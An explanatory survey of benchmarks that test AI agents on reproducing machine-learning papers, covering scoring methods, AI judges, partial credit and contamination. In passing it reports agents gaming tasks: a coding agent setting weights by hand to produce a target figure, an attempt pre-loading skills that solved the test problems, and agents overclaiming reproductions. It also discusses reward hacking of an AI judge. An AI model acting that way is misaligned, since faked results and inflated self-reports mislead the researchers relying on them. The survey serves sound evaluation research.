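The newest published scores are much higher. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team listed 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 under the name "PaperBench". According to a footnote, these are Code-Dev scores, averaged over three runs with OpenAI's basic scaffold and graded by Claude Opus 4.6. They are not comparable with the 21.0% on the full benchmark, for which scores of 2026 models are hard to find. The closest earlier figure is o1's 43.4%, which came from a different scaffold and judge. The Decoder,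 a technology news site, describes Qwen's benchmarks as internal.

Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results, full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05, which would convert a Code-Dev score of 93% to a full score of about 47%. This is a rough guess because the relationship was weak even for o1 and may be quite different for newer models. The rise in scores since 2025 probably reflects a large improvement in writing research code, but contamination may account for some of it. Almost all of the 20 papers have public code, and Starace and colleagues warned at launch that later models might have learned it in training.

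### Partial credit without the result

If a submission can earn most of its points without reproducing a finding, a high average score is poor evidence that an agent can replicate many papers. Two benchmarks from other sciences show how widely average scores and replication rates can differ.

UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agent must reconstruct a key experiment in the field's own simulation software. The evaluator then deletes all of the agent's outputs, reruns the submitted code in a clean, offline environment, and gives credit only for evidence from this rerun. For example, a claim that a simulation converged earns credit only if the rerun records the convergence. As in PaperBench, the task score is a weighted sum over the leaves of a rubric, but UniPat AI also counts how many tasks score above 90%.

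OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working in the Codex scaffold, had the highest average score at 59.08%, but passed the 90% threshold on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten combinations of model and scaffold passed it. Requiring agents to regenerate the evidence makes the partial score more trustworthy, but agents still get some of that score for setting up the right model and running it, so 59% does not mean that the agent confirmed 59% of the findings. In *PRBench* (2026), which covers 30 physics papers, the best agent scored 34% overall, but no agent reproduced any paper from start to finish. The agents understood the methods moderately well but consistently failed to produce accurate data.

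The percentages do not apply to training code, because these tasks are different and simulation software has its own difficulties. But the same remedy would work for any paper benchmark, which can report the share of papers reproduced alongside the average score.

### Judging a paper by one number

A simpler way to avoid giving credit for unfinished work is to pick one result per paper and check whether the agent obtained it. *RECLAIM* (September 2026) does this for 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference. Each paper has a "match target", which is the experiment that takes the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. The target includes the value that experiment produced and the performance a new run must reach. For example, one paper claims that its method can adapt image-and-text models without computing gradients backwards through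 the network. Its match target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, using a small model and 16 training examples per class.

The agent is given the target value but has to find the exact configuration behind it in the paper. It also gets whatever the paper's authors released, and the benchmark has three tiers based on what that includes. In the Run tier, the authors released code, data and trained weights. In the Retrain tier, the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model first. In the Reimplement tier, the data are public but there is no code. Only this tier tests rebuilding, and contamination is less of a concern there because the authors never published an implementation that a model could have memorised.

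Each task comes with enough GPU time for the chosen experiment, up to 96 hours on an H100. When the agent stops, another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits the evidence. It treats the agent's report as unverified, traces every number to the run that produced it, and checks that the agent used the right data and settings. It can recompute a metric from saved outputs but does not repeat the experiment. It then scores the attempt from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. The score is zero if the agent copied the number from the paper or wrote it directly into the code.

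The developers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 once per paper in the same plain scaffold. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the results do not show what the strongest systems of 2026 could do. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of the Run papers, 27% of the Retrain papers and 12% of the Reimplement papers. Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest rate in the Reimplement tier, 15%, one paper more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The four agents together succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts at that tier.

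Missing code is a plausible reason for the decline, but the tiers contain different papers, and papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons. *From Reproduction to Replication* runs a cleaner test by removing code from the same papers step by step.

More GPU time would not have helped much, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of what they were allowed. On the 12 papers that needed the most computing, the agents used 6.2% of their allowance and succeeded once in 48 attempts. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the numbers in the paper. More than half of these cases were in the Reimplement tier. Agents that succeeded tended to check a component against some quantity in the paper before starting a longer GPU run, and so did for themselves part of what a grader's short tests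 do.

The agents also assessed their own work inaccurately. They claimed 128 reproductions in total, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed too many (43, with 10 confirmed), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few (19, with 27 confirmed).

Scoring one number may also fail agents that rebuilt the code correctly. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance, in some cases perhaps only because of seed noise. The audit score preserves some of this information, since a score of 6 or more marks at least a partial result. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached that level on 67% of the papers and MiniMax-M2.7 on 27%, a much wider spread than in full reproductions, which ranged from 15% to 27% across the four agents. Partial scores therefore distinguish agents better, though the strict rate is a better measure of how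 often someone could rely on them.

### What papers leave out

Even a perfect programmer may fail to reproduce a paper that omits an important setting. OpenFold's developers, for example, could not tell exactly how DeepMind had filtered its data. The problem is common in *RECLAIM*, where only 20 of the 100 estimates of computing time could come directly from the paper. For seven of its papers, the released configuration file or documentation contradicts the paper. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore measure the quality of scientific writing as much as the agent's ability.

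PaperBench uses addenda in which the original authors clarify their papers and mark some parts as out of scope, so the agent is less likely to fail because of a detail it could not have known. The drawbacks are that the specification is more complete than the published paper and that building the benchmark requires help from busy researchers. *PAPERBENCHX* relies on independent experts instead. For each task, an expert builds and runs a private version of the experiment to prove that it can be done with the materials provided, and lists other valid methods that should also earn credit. This took about ten hours of doctoral-level work per task.

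Nobody reproduced the papers in *RECLAIM* on the same computers, so its developers cannot say how many of the 76 near misses were due to the agent, seed noise, different hardware or an error in the paper.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite view of missing details. They argue that a paper necessarily records only part of the work behind a discovery, so replicating it requires the same kind of exploration as original research. On this view, a benchmark that supplies every missing detail removes the most interesting part of the task.

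Both positions are reasonable because they concern different abilities. A test of programming should have a complete specification, but a test of scientific judgement can leave gaps as long as the grader accepts any sensible way of filling them.

### Replica: missing figures as training material

Falck and colleagues at Inherent, a company that builds AI agents for research, put this view into practice in their benchmark, Replica. They collected 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science, published between 1990 and 2026. A language model found and blacked out the figures that show results, and the researchers checked every task by hand. The resulting 310 tasks each have one missing figure. The agent must run experiments to regenerate it, and has 60 minutes, internet access and one-seventh of an H200 GPU.

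Most modern experiments do not fit into an hour on a fraction of a GPU, so the agent often has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim. This is another decision that the agent cannot look up in the paper. Replica is also a looser test of rebuilding than PaperBench, because an agent can do well with a smaller experiment and never write the paper's full training pipeline.

PaperBench's rubrics took weeks to write, which is far too slow for producing training tasks in large numbers. In Replica, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the criteria concern the paper's claims and not the details of a plot. A second model, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, then spends ten minutes examining the agent's code, its logs and the original figure, and can rerun the code. It scores five qualities from 0 to 1: visual similarity, support for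 the claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The final score is their average.

This score also serves as the reward for training an agent called Faraday, which is based on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small language model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday decides what to investigate and gives instructions to Codex, a tool that can write the code. During training, Faraday makes eight attempts at each task, and the judge scores each attempt three times to reduce noise. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

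An hour-long attempt contains many steps, and a single score at the end does not show which of them helped, so the judge also assigns a weight uₖ to each step k. The weights satisfy Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ, where nₖ is the number of tokens in step k, so they shift credit between steps without changing the overall size of the update. Falck and colleagues say these weights and the repeated scoring kept the training stable.

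Faraday trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. The other 68 tasks, from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and materials research, were used only for testing. On these, Faraday scored on average 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 in Codex, and it beat both on 60% of the tasks. It beat both on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those, so the 60% figure is the better guide to its performance on new papers.

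The gain seems to come from the training. Before it, the same small model with the same access to Codex was the weakest agent in the comparison, so adding an untrained manager to Codex did not help. Falck and colleagues also spent 24 rounds automatically rewriting the prompt for Codex alone, with the judge's feedback available, but this closed little of the gap.

Two examples give some idea of the difference Faraday made. One paper trains neural networks to produce signals with precise timing. When training failed at first, Codex began to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing the method. Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. In another task, an agent learns crafting skills in a game and reuses them on new problems. Claude's best attempt gave the agent a ready-made library of skills, some of which already solved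 the test problems, while Faraday had the agent learn the skills in a separate phase. Faraday's advantage was largest in these cases, so they do not show how often such differences occur.

### How far to trust AI judges

All of these scores depend on a language model's verdict, because grading a single PaperBench submission takes a human expert tens of hours. To check their judge, Starace and colleagues had people grade partial replications of five papers, leaf by leaf, and compared their verdicts with the judge's. They measured agreement with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's passes that the humans also passed, and recall R is the share of the humans' passes that the judge also passed. They computed F1 separately for passes and fails and averaged the results. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.83, and random guessing scored 0.49. The larger o1 scored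 only 0.84, at more than twelve times the cost.

The judge's errors cannot be spread evenly over all submissions. Its F1 of 0.83 suggests an error on about one leaf in six, but if it wrongly passed one in six failed leaves everywhere, an empty folder would score about 17%, and the weakest agent in OpenAI's main experiment scored only 2.6% in total. The judge probably has little trouble with work that is plainly missing and more with code that looks right but contains a subtle fault. Agents of 2026 write much more code that looks right but has such faults, so the accuracy that OpenAI measured in 2025 may not hold for them. The risk is greatest in Code-Dev, where the code is not run and execution cannot expose the fault.

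The auditor in *RECLAIM* has access to results as well as code, and its developers checked it more thoroughly. Human graders scored all 396 attempts that got under way, without seeing the auditor's score, and the auditor's judgments of which attempts were reproductions matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. If the auditor wrongly accepted as many attempts as it wrongly rejected, the humans would have rejected about 13 of its 73 reproductions and accepted about 13 attempts that it rejected. The overall rate would then be about right, but the verdict on a single paper would still be unreliable. Each attempt had only one human grader, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

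A judge may also favour work by its own family of models. *PAPERBENCHX* tests GPT-5.6 Sol and also uses it to grade the requirements that need expert interpretation. Qwen used a Claude model to grade two other Claude models, though Qwen's own model scored highest. *RECLAIM* avoids this problem because its auditor is a Claude model and the paper tested no Claude models.

Even the human rankings used as a standard in Replica are unreliable. Falck and colleagues paid researchers who had or were pursuing PhDs to rank attempts at the same task from best to worst. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on the order of a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of attempts.

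| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a human | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge without a rubric and a human | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric judge is consistent with itself but agrees with people only a little better than chance. Part of the reason is that Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the rubric judge and the simpler judge disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Even so, the small difference between 0.19 and 0.15 is weak support for their conclusion that the judge reliably captures human taste.

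The weakness matters more in Replica than in PaperBench because Faraday was trained on this judge's scores and the same kind of judge then measured its improvement. Some of the gain could come from learning what the judge scores highly. Falck and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may be less of a danger when a judge reviews a whole attempt afterwards than when an agent faces a fixed test, but they leave open whether this will hold at larger scale.

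Their most direct check was a second study, in which human experts compared attempts by Faraday, Claude and Codex. The experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, significantly more often than chance. The judge had already strongly favored Faraday in all 41 cases, so the experts confirmed many of its clearest verdicts, but the study cannot show that people prefer Faraday's work on average. Falck and colleagues say that showing this would take a larger study on randomly chosen tasks.

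## Restoring missing code and rebuilding one small experiment

A test that removes only part of the original code can rely less on an AI judge. The remaining code determines each missing function's name, inputs and outputs, so the grader can run ordinary tests on whatever the agent writes. Removing code gradually also helps explain why agents do worse without it. The tiers of *RECLAIM* with and without code contain different papers, but deleting more and more functions from the same codebase changes only the amount of missing code.

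### Removing more and more functions

In June 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University posted *From Reproduction to Replication*, which describes AutoExperiment, their test of whether AI agents can restore missing research code. In each task, the agent gets a machine-learning paper, its codebase with n key functions removed, and the command that runs the experiment. The agent must write the missing functions, run the experiment in an isolated environment and reproduce the paper's results. With n = 0, the task would be a rerun of the existing code, and as n grows, it approaches a full rebuild.

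Success fell rapidly as n increased. Agents that could run and debug their code did better than language models working through a fixed sequence of steps.

Some of the decline occurs because the probabilities of writing each function correctly multiply. In a hypothetical example, if an agent writes any one function correctly 80% of the time and the experiment works only if every function is correct, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks with one missing function, 51% with three, 33% with five and 11% with ten. This assumes that a function is equally hard to write however much of the other code is missing. If an agent's real success rate falls faster than this, each function is probably harder to write with less surrounding code. That would matter more for rebuilding, because an agent that writes a whole pipeline has no surrounding code to learn from.

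The Carnegie Mellon researchers also found a large gap between Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and Pass@5, the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts succeeds. The agents could often produce working code but did not do so reliably. A user would need a way to tell which attempt was correct, so the researchers suggest adding a verifier to select it.

Agents have since come close to solving the easiest version of the task, in which no code is missing. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy has saturated on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can rerun scientific code. Capable agents also exposed flaws in the benchmark that would have been hard to anticipate with weaker ones, so the researchers released a corrected version and a further set of tasks unlike the originals. They still find the corrected version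 useful for comparing agents' efficiency and reliability.

Agents that saturate one benchmark may still fail to rerun other papers' experiments. The best agent in *RECLAIM*, which did not test the strongest models, reproduced only 41% of the papers in the Run tier. Scores of newer models on AutoExperiment are hard to find, so the steep decline describes the agents of 2025.

### LMR-Bench: testing single functions

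*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea on a smaller scale, with 28 tasks from 23 papers on language modelling. The agent gets the paper, the code repository with one or more functions removed, and a short description of what each missing function should do. Seven tasks concern training objectives and optimisation, and five concern evaluation metrics, so many of the missing functions are parts of a training pipeline.

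To make the tests, experts got each paper's original code running, then recorded the inputs and outputs of the chosen function. Each function has about three test cases and must pass all of them. The comparison depends on the task. For an optimisation function, the grader measures the numerical difference from the recorded output, while for a function that produces text, the output only has to be similar enough to the original. Preparing one paper took about five hours, compared with several weeks for each PaperBench rubric.

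Yan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in two set-ups. In the simpler one, the model got the paper and the relevant code in a single prompt and returned the function. In the other, it worked as an agent in the OpenHands scaffold, where it could run commands and edit files. An AI judge and human experts also graded the code. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks out of 28.

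| Model | Set-up | Passed all tests | Completely correct, AI judge | Completely correct, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single prompt | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Single prompt | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| o4-mini | Single prompt | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenHands | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | OpenHands | 10 | 10 | 11 |

All three models passed fewer tests as agents than with a single prompt. The differences are only two to four tasks, so they are weak evidence that the scaffold lowered scores, but it clearly gave these models little help. The scores are also dated, since Yan and colleagues first posted the benchmark in June 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and scores for later models are hard to find.

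A second experiment suggests that the benchmark mostly measures whether a model can turn a paper's equations into one correct function. When Yan and colleagues removed the whole repository and left the agents with only the paper, the number of tasks passed barely changed. GPT-4o went from seven to six, GPT-4.1 stayed at nine, and o4-mini went from ten to eleven. Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the missing functions are self-contained. Rebuilding a pipeline requires writing such functions, but it also requires making many of them work together, which the benchmark leaves out.

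Agents can make serious mistakes even when writing a single function. Yan and colleagues attribute 43% of the agents' errors to an incomplete understanding of the problem, 28% to fragile code and 14% to missing something in another file. Another 10% came from badly parsed papers, in which formulas often lost symbols or came out in the wrong order. In one such case, the agent had to write a form of attention that covers only selected blocks of the text, but it wrote ordinary attention over every position and never used the list of selected blocks.

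An error in the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows how easily a wrong function can seem to work. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. Both changes are relative to a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model before training. The loss is

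L = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The constant β, typically between 0.1 and 0.5, controls how close the model stays to the reference. The agent, using o4-mini, divided by β instead of multiplying by it. With β = 0.1, this changes the loss as if β were 10, a hundred times too large. At the start of training Δ is zero, so both versions give a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a check of the initial loss would miss the error. Once Δ reaches 1, the correct loss is still 0.64, while the agent's is below 0.0001 and its gradient is close to zero, so the model almost stops learning. The code would run and the loss would fall, but the model would hardly change. A unit test catches the error if Δ is not zero and β is not 1, since multiplying and dividing by 1 give the same answer.

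### The case against grading by AI judge alone

Yan and colleagues object that PaperBench relies entirely on a language model to grade submissions, without tests or other automatic checks that would make the grades objective and repeatable. They mainly argue that a method usually has several valid implementations. A unit test accepts any of them because it checks only the output. They found that their own judge, which compared the agent's function with the original, favoured code that looked similar to the original.

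The results partly support this. GPT-4.1 with a single prompt passed the tests on 12 tasks, but the judge rated only two of its functions completely correct, so the judge found fault with at least ten that passed. Humans rated nine of its functions completely correct. Across the benchmark, the judge and the humans agreed on 62.5% of verdicts, and in most disagreements the humans accepted code that the judge had rejected.

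A judge can also be too generous, which is worse for a benchmark meant to measure working code. When o4-mini had only the paper, the judge rated 13 of its functions completely correct, but only 11 functions passed the tests, so at least two of those 13 must have failed. Yan and colleagues say that when humans rejected code the judge had accepted, it was usually because the code failed to run.

They still recommend using both methods, because three test cases cannot cover every edge case. Twelve of GPT-4.1's functions passed the tests, but human graders judged only nine fully correct, so at least three passed without satisfying the graders. The graders may have been too strict, or the tests too easy. More varied test inputs would help, as the DPO example shows.

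Unit tests would suit PaperBench less well because it lets the agent decide how to structure the code. A benchmark could get some of the advantages of both approaches by specifying the interfaces of a few critical functions, such as the loss, and letting the agent structure the rest.

### Twelve models rebuild a debate experiment

Rebuilding at least one small experiment from scratch became realistic soon after Yan and colleagues, in 2025, called rebuilding an entire project "an unrealistic expectation for current LLM agents". A researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, gave 12 OpenAI models three attempts each at the same rebuilding task. The models were released over about three years and ranged from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6.

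The task comes from *AI Safety via Debate*, in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that people could supervise AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question. They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from only six visible pixels. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels until the judge has six and picks a winner. The debaters choose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with trained models. The search simulates many continuations of the game and concentrates on the moves that have worked best so far.

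A correct rebuild therefore needs a training pipeline for the judge and a working search for the debaters. The MATS researcher listed 14 requirements and counted how many each attempt met.

GPT-3 tried to write the digit classifier but soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly but made other mistakes, such as not training it on sparse pixels or having the debaters play at random. GPT-4 got both the judge and the debate wrong. GPT-4 Turbo relied heavily on placeholder functions in place of the hardest parts, and GPT-4o either did the same or got the search wrong. o1 was the first model to build a real search tree and debate, but only on its third attempt.

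GPT-4.1 and o3 produced code that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors. In one case, the code lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns. Suppose a simulated game is worth v = +1 if the honest debater wins and −1 if the liar wins. The search keeps an average value Q for each possible move and tends to choose moves with a high Q. Q should be the average of v on the honest debater's turns and the average of −v on the liar's turns, because the liar wants the opposite result. Without the minus sign, the liar looks for the pixels that most help its opponent, so the two players cooperate instead of competing.

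This bug would probably make the experiment look more successful, because the true digit should win more often when both debaters help the judge. A careless reader could take that as strong support for debate. A simple check, which needs no reference implementation, is to compare the liar's win rate with that of a liar that makes random moves. A liar that searches properly should win more often than the random one, while the cooperative liar should win less often.

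Most attempts by the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6. Three attempts is a small sample, though, and a model with a true success rate of only 37% would succeed in all three about 5% of the time. One person wrote the requirements, and no second grader checked the counts. The paper is also well known and had been public for years before any of these models came out, so newer models may have done better partly because they were trained on more discussion or code related to it. The results are good evidence that recent models can rebuild this experiment, but they cannot show how well they would do on an unfamiliar one.

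### How a pass-or-fail score can hide progress

The MATS researcher argues from the results of the 12 models that this ability improved predictably, and that anyone who measured partial progress could have seen the trend years earlier. The models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The ability seemed to appear all at once with GPT-5 because almost every earlier attempt failed when graded on whether the whole experiment was correct.

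This could happen because, if a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability p¹⁴.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 | Chance of at least one full success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.0 | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| 0.70 | 9.8 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 11.2 | 4% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 12.6 | 23% | 54% |
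| 0.95 | 13.3 | 49% | 87% |
| 0.99 | 13.9 | 87% | 99.8% |

Steady progress can look sudden when only complete success counts. A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 meets four more requirements on average, but it will probably still have no complete success in three attempts. Improving from 0.80 to 0.99 adds fewer than three requirements but raises the rate of complete success from 4% to 87%.

The calculation assumes that meeting one requirement is independent of meeting the others, which is doubtful here. A model that leaves the search as a placeholder is likely to fail every requirement that involves the search. If models always met either all 14 requirements or none, a 90% chance of meeting each one would also be a 90% chance of meeting them all, and the pass-or-fail score would lose no information. Real tasks lie between full independence and full dependence. The number of requirements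 met is better evidence of gradual progress, and it rose over several generations of models.

Calling the progress predictable is a stronger claim than calling it gradual. The researcher already knew the outcome when looking back at the trend. Someone in 2023 could have seen the count rising without knowing how hard the remaining requirements would be, or whether progress would continue. To forecast a date for complete success, they would have needed a reason to expect the last few requirements to take about as long as the earlier ones.

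The researcher also argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning with automatic checks, because the attempts were too poor for a check to tell them apart. A pass-or-fail reward would certainly have been useless, since at p = 0.50 a model would succeed only about once in 16,000 attempts. A reward for each requirement might have worked better, because the researcher's counts differed between GPT-3.5 and its successors. However, training compares attempts by the same model, and those may all have failed in similar ways. This argument is part of a wider dispute about whether AI systems improve mainly at tasks that are easy to check.

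Similar gaps appear on larger benchmarks. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question and incomplete starter code from influential AI papers, and asked them to design and carry out the experiment. Agents scored 20% to 35% on separate aspects, such as the design or the correctness of the code, but only 0.5% of attempts produced a complete, working experiment. The need to succeed at every step could explain much of this gap, since four independent steps that each succeed 27% of the time would all succeed in about 0.5% of attempts. The low completion rate therefore does not show that the agents almost always failed at each step.

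The choice of score can change which model ranks first. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) covers ordinary software tasks and reports both the share of tasks fully solved and a partial score weighted by the scope of the work. In the Claude Code scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 fully solved the most tasks (37.8%, against 33.7% for GPT-5.5), but GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score (59.7% against 51.3%). Across 12 models, the average share of tasks fully solved fell from 55.2% on easy tasks to 7.4% on hard ones, while the partial score fell less steeply, from 69.3% to 28.1%.

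*SWE-Nexus* also gives a reason to be careful with calculations that assume attempts are independent. If every model had a 7.4% chance of solving each hard task, four independent attempts would solve about 26% of them, but the actual figure was 10.2%. The models mostly failed the same tasks each time, probably because of particular obstacles that more attempts did not overcome. Partial scores also rose with more attempts, from 28.1% to 36.3%, which suggests that the models could often get further without finishing.

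Partial scores have the opposite weakness, because they count a serious mistake the same as a minor one. In the debate experiment, code with a missing minus sign might meet 13 of the 14 requirements and score 93%, even though it does not test debate at all. A grader can reduce the problem by naming a few essential requirements in advance, such as that the liar tries to win, and reporting both the average score and the number of attempts that meet all the essential ones. For a language-model pipeline, the essential requirements would include a causal mask and correctly shifted targets.

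## Reproducing known speed-ups in GPT-2 training

The MATS researcher had to write 14 requirements by hand to grade a single experiment. A public contest to train GPT-2 as fast as possible makes grading easier, because every winning entry comes with its code and training time. A tester can give an agent the previous winner's code, describe the next improvement, and time a training run with the agent's code.

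### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan started this contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in mid-2024. Contestants compete to train a small GPT-2 model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, using FineWeb, a collection of web text, and a machine with eight H100 GPUs. The starting code took 45 minutes, and by May 2025 the record was just under 3 minutes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes.

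Some records changed a single setting, such as the batch size, while others rewrote the attention layer or the code that runs on the GPU. The best-known result is Muon, an optimiser that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes when it first appeared. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix, as AdamW does, but then evens out the average's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. It scales the matrix down to a matrix X and repeats the step

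X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

several times. Each step turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, for example, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one step and 0.999 after two, and smaller values also approach 1 after more steps. The update then moves the weights by similar amounts in all directions, including those where the gradient was small. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, both very large language models, later adopted Muon, so at least one idea from the contest works far beyond GPT-2's size.

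### Turning records into tasks

Researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh built *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* from the first 21 records. In each task, an agent gets the training script from one record and has to match the next record by making the script reach a loss of 3.28 sooner, without changing the data files or the way the script logs its results. There are 19 tasks because the researchers left out one step between records, where the whole gain came from a newer version of PyTorch.

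The agent edits a working pipeline, which is a smaller job than writing one from scratch. It may also get a hint describing what the next record changed, written as pseudocode, a prose explanation or an imitation of a short research paper. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints from the real code changes, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

The score is the fraction of the speed-up recovered. If the earlier record takes t₁ minutes, the next record takes t₂, and the agent's script takes t, then

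score = (t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₂).

In the Muon task, t₁ is 31.4 minutes and t₂ is 24.9 minutes. An agent whose script takes 28.0 minutes scores 3.4/6.5, or 52%. Returning the script unchanged scores zero, and a time of 24.0 minutes, which beats the human record, would score 114%. The researchers reran the human records on their own machines so that hardware differences would not affect the comparison.

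The benchmark's overall score is the plain average over tasks, although the time saved differs greatly between them. The first record saved 13.6 minutes and the last only 3.5 seconds. Saving one second adds about 0.1 percentage points to the score on the first task and 28 on the last, so small random differences in timing affect scores much more for late records.

### How much the agents of early 2025 recovered

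The researchers tested four models, all from early 2025, in five versions of a search scaffold. At each of 20 steps, the model edits a script, the scaffold runs it for up to an hour on eight H100s, and the model summarises what happened. The versions differ in whether the next edit starts from the original script, the fastest script so far or one that crashed. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 6,840 agent runs of about ten hours each.

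Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. The table shows the results with hints for the most elaborate scaffold, which develops several scripts in parallel and sometimes goes back to repair a broken one.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| Prose | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
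| Short paper | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 37% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

Even the best combination recovered less than half of the speed-up. These models are several generations old, so the figures are now mainly useful for showing how the form of a specification affects the result.

Pseudocode was clearly the most useful single hint for o3-mini, but adding other hints often made its results worse. In the simplest scaffold, where every attempt edits the original script, o3-mini recovered 40% with pseudocode alone and 24% with all three hints. The researchers suggest that o3-mini makes poor use of long prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did better with all three hints, but a single hint often left it worse off than none because it attempted a complicated change and introduced bugs. Without hints, it frequently made no effective change and scored about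 zero.

Documentation did not help either. One record cut the training time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing fast custom forms of attention. PyTorch released it in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it. When the researchers gave the models a blog post with examples of its use, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 9% to 7%. The drops are small and concern one record, but they suggest that giving an agent documentation for an unfamiliar library did not, at that time, make up for the library's absence from its training data.

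Later records were harder to reproduce than earlier ones. With pseudocode and the scaffold in the table, o3-mini recovered more than half of the speed-up on six of the first nine tasks, but never more than 30% on the later ones. The researchers attribute this to the growing complexity of the changes. In their conference slides, they also note that three consecutive records depend on FlexAttention.

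In another experiment, o3-mini had to continue from its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up and 20% of the second, and by the third it gained nothing. When it started from the human code, it had recovered about 60% of the second speed-up. Continuing from its own code is closer to rebuilding a whole pipeline, where an agent must also work from code containing its own earlier mistakes. The drop in performance suggests that the main results overstate how well these agents would have done over a longer project.

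### Whether the models had seen the answers

All the records are public, so the models may have learned some of them in training. The researchers ran no dedicated test for this. They point out that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell well short of the human times, and say that such tests may become necessary as scores rise. The low scores make it unlikely that the models reproduced whole solutions from memory, but a partly remembered solution could still have helped.

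The results without hints are a reason to take this possibility seriously. In every scaffold, o3-mini recovered about 100% of the first speed-up unaided. That record tuned the learning rate and added rotary embeddings, a common way of encoding each token's position, so general knowledge would have been enough. More surprisingly, o3-mini also recovered 63% to 67% of the second speed-up, which came from Muon. It may have remembered Muon or saved time in some other way, and it is impossible to tell which from the score. With pseudocode describing Muon, it recovered only 37% to 55%, so implementing the real idea was apparently harder for it than whatever it did without hints.

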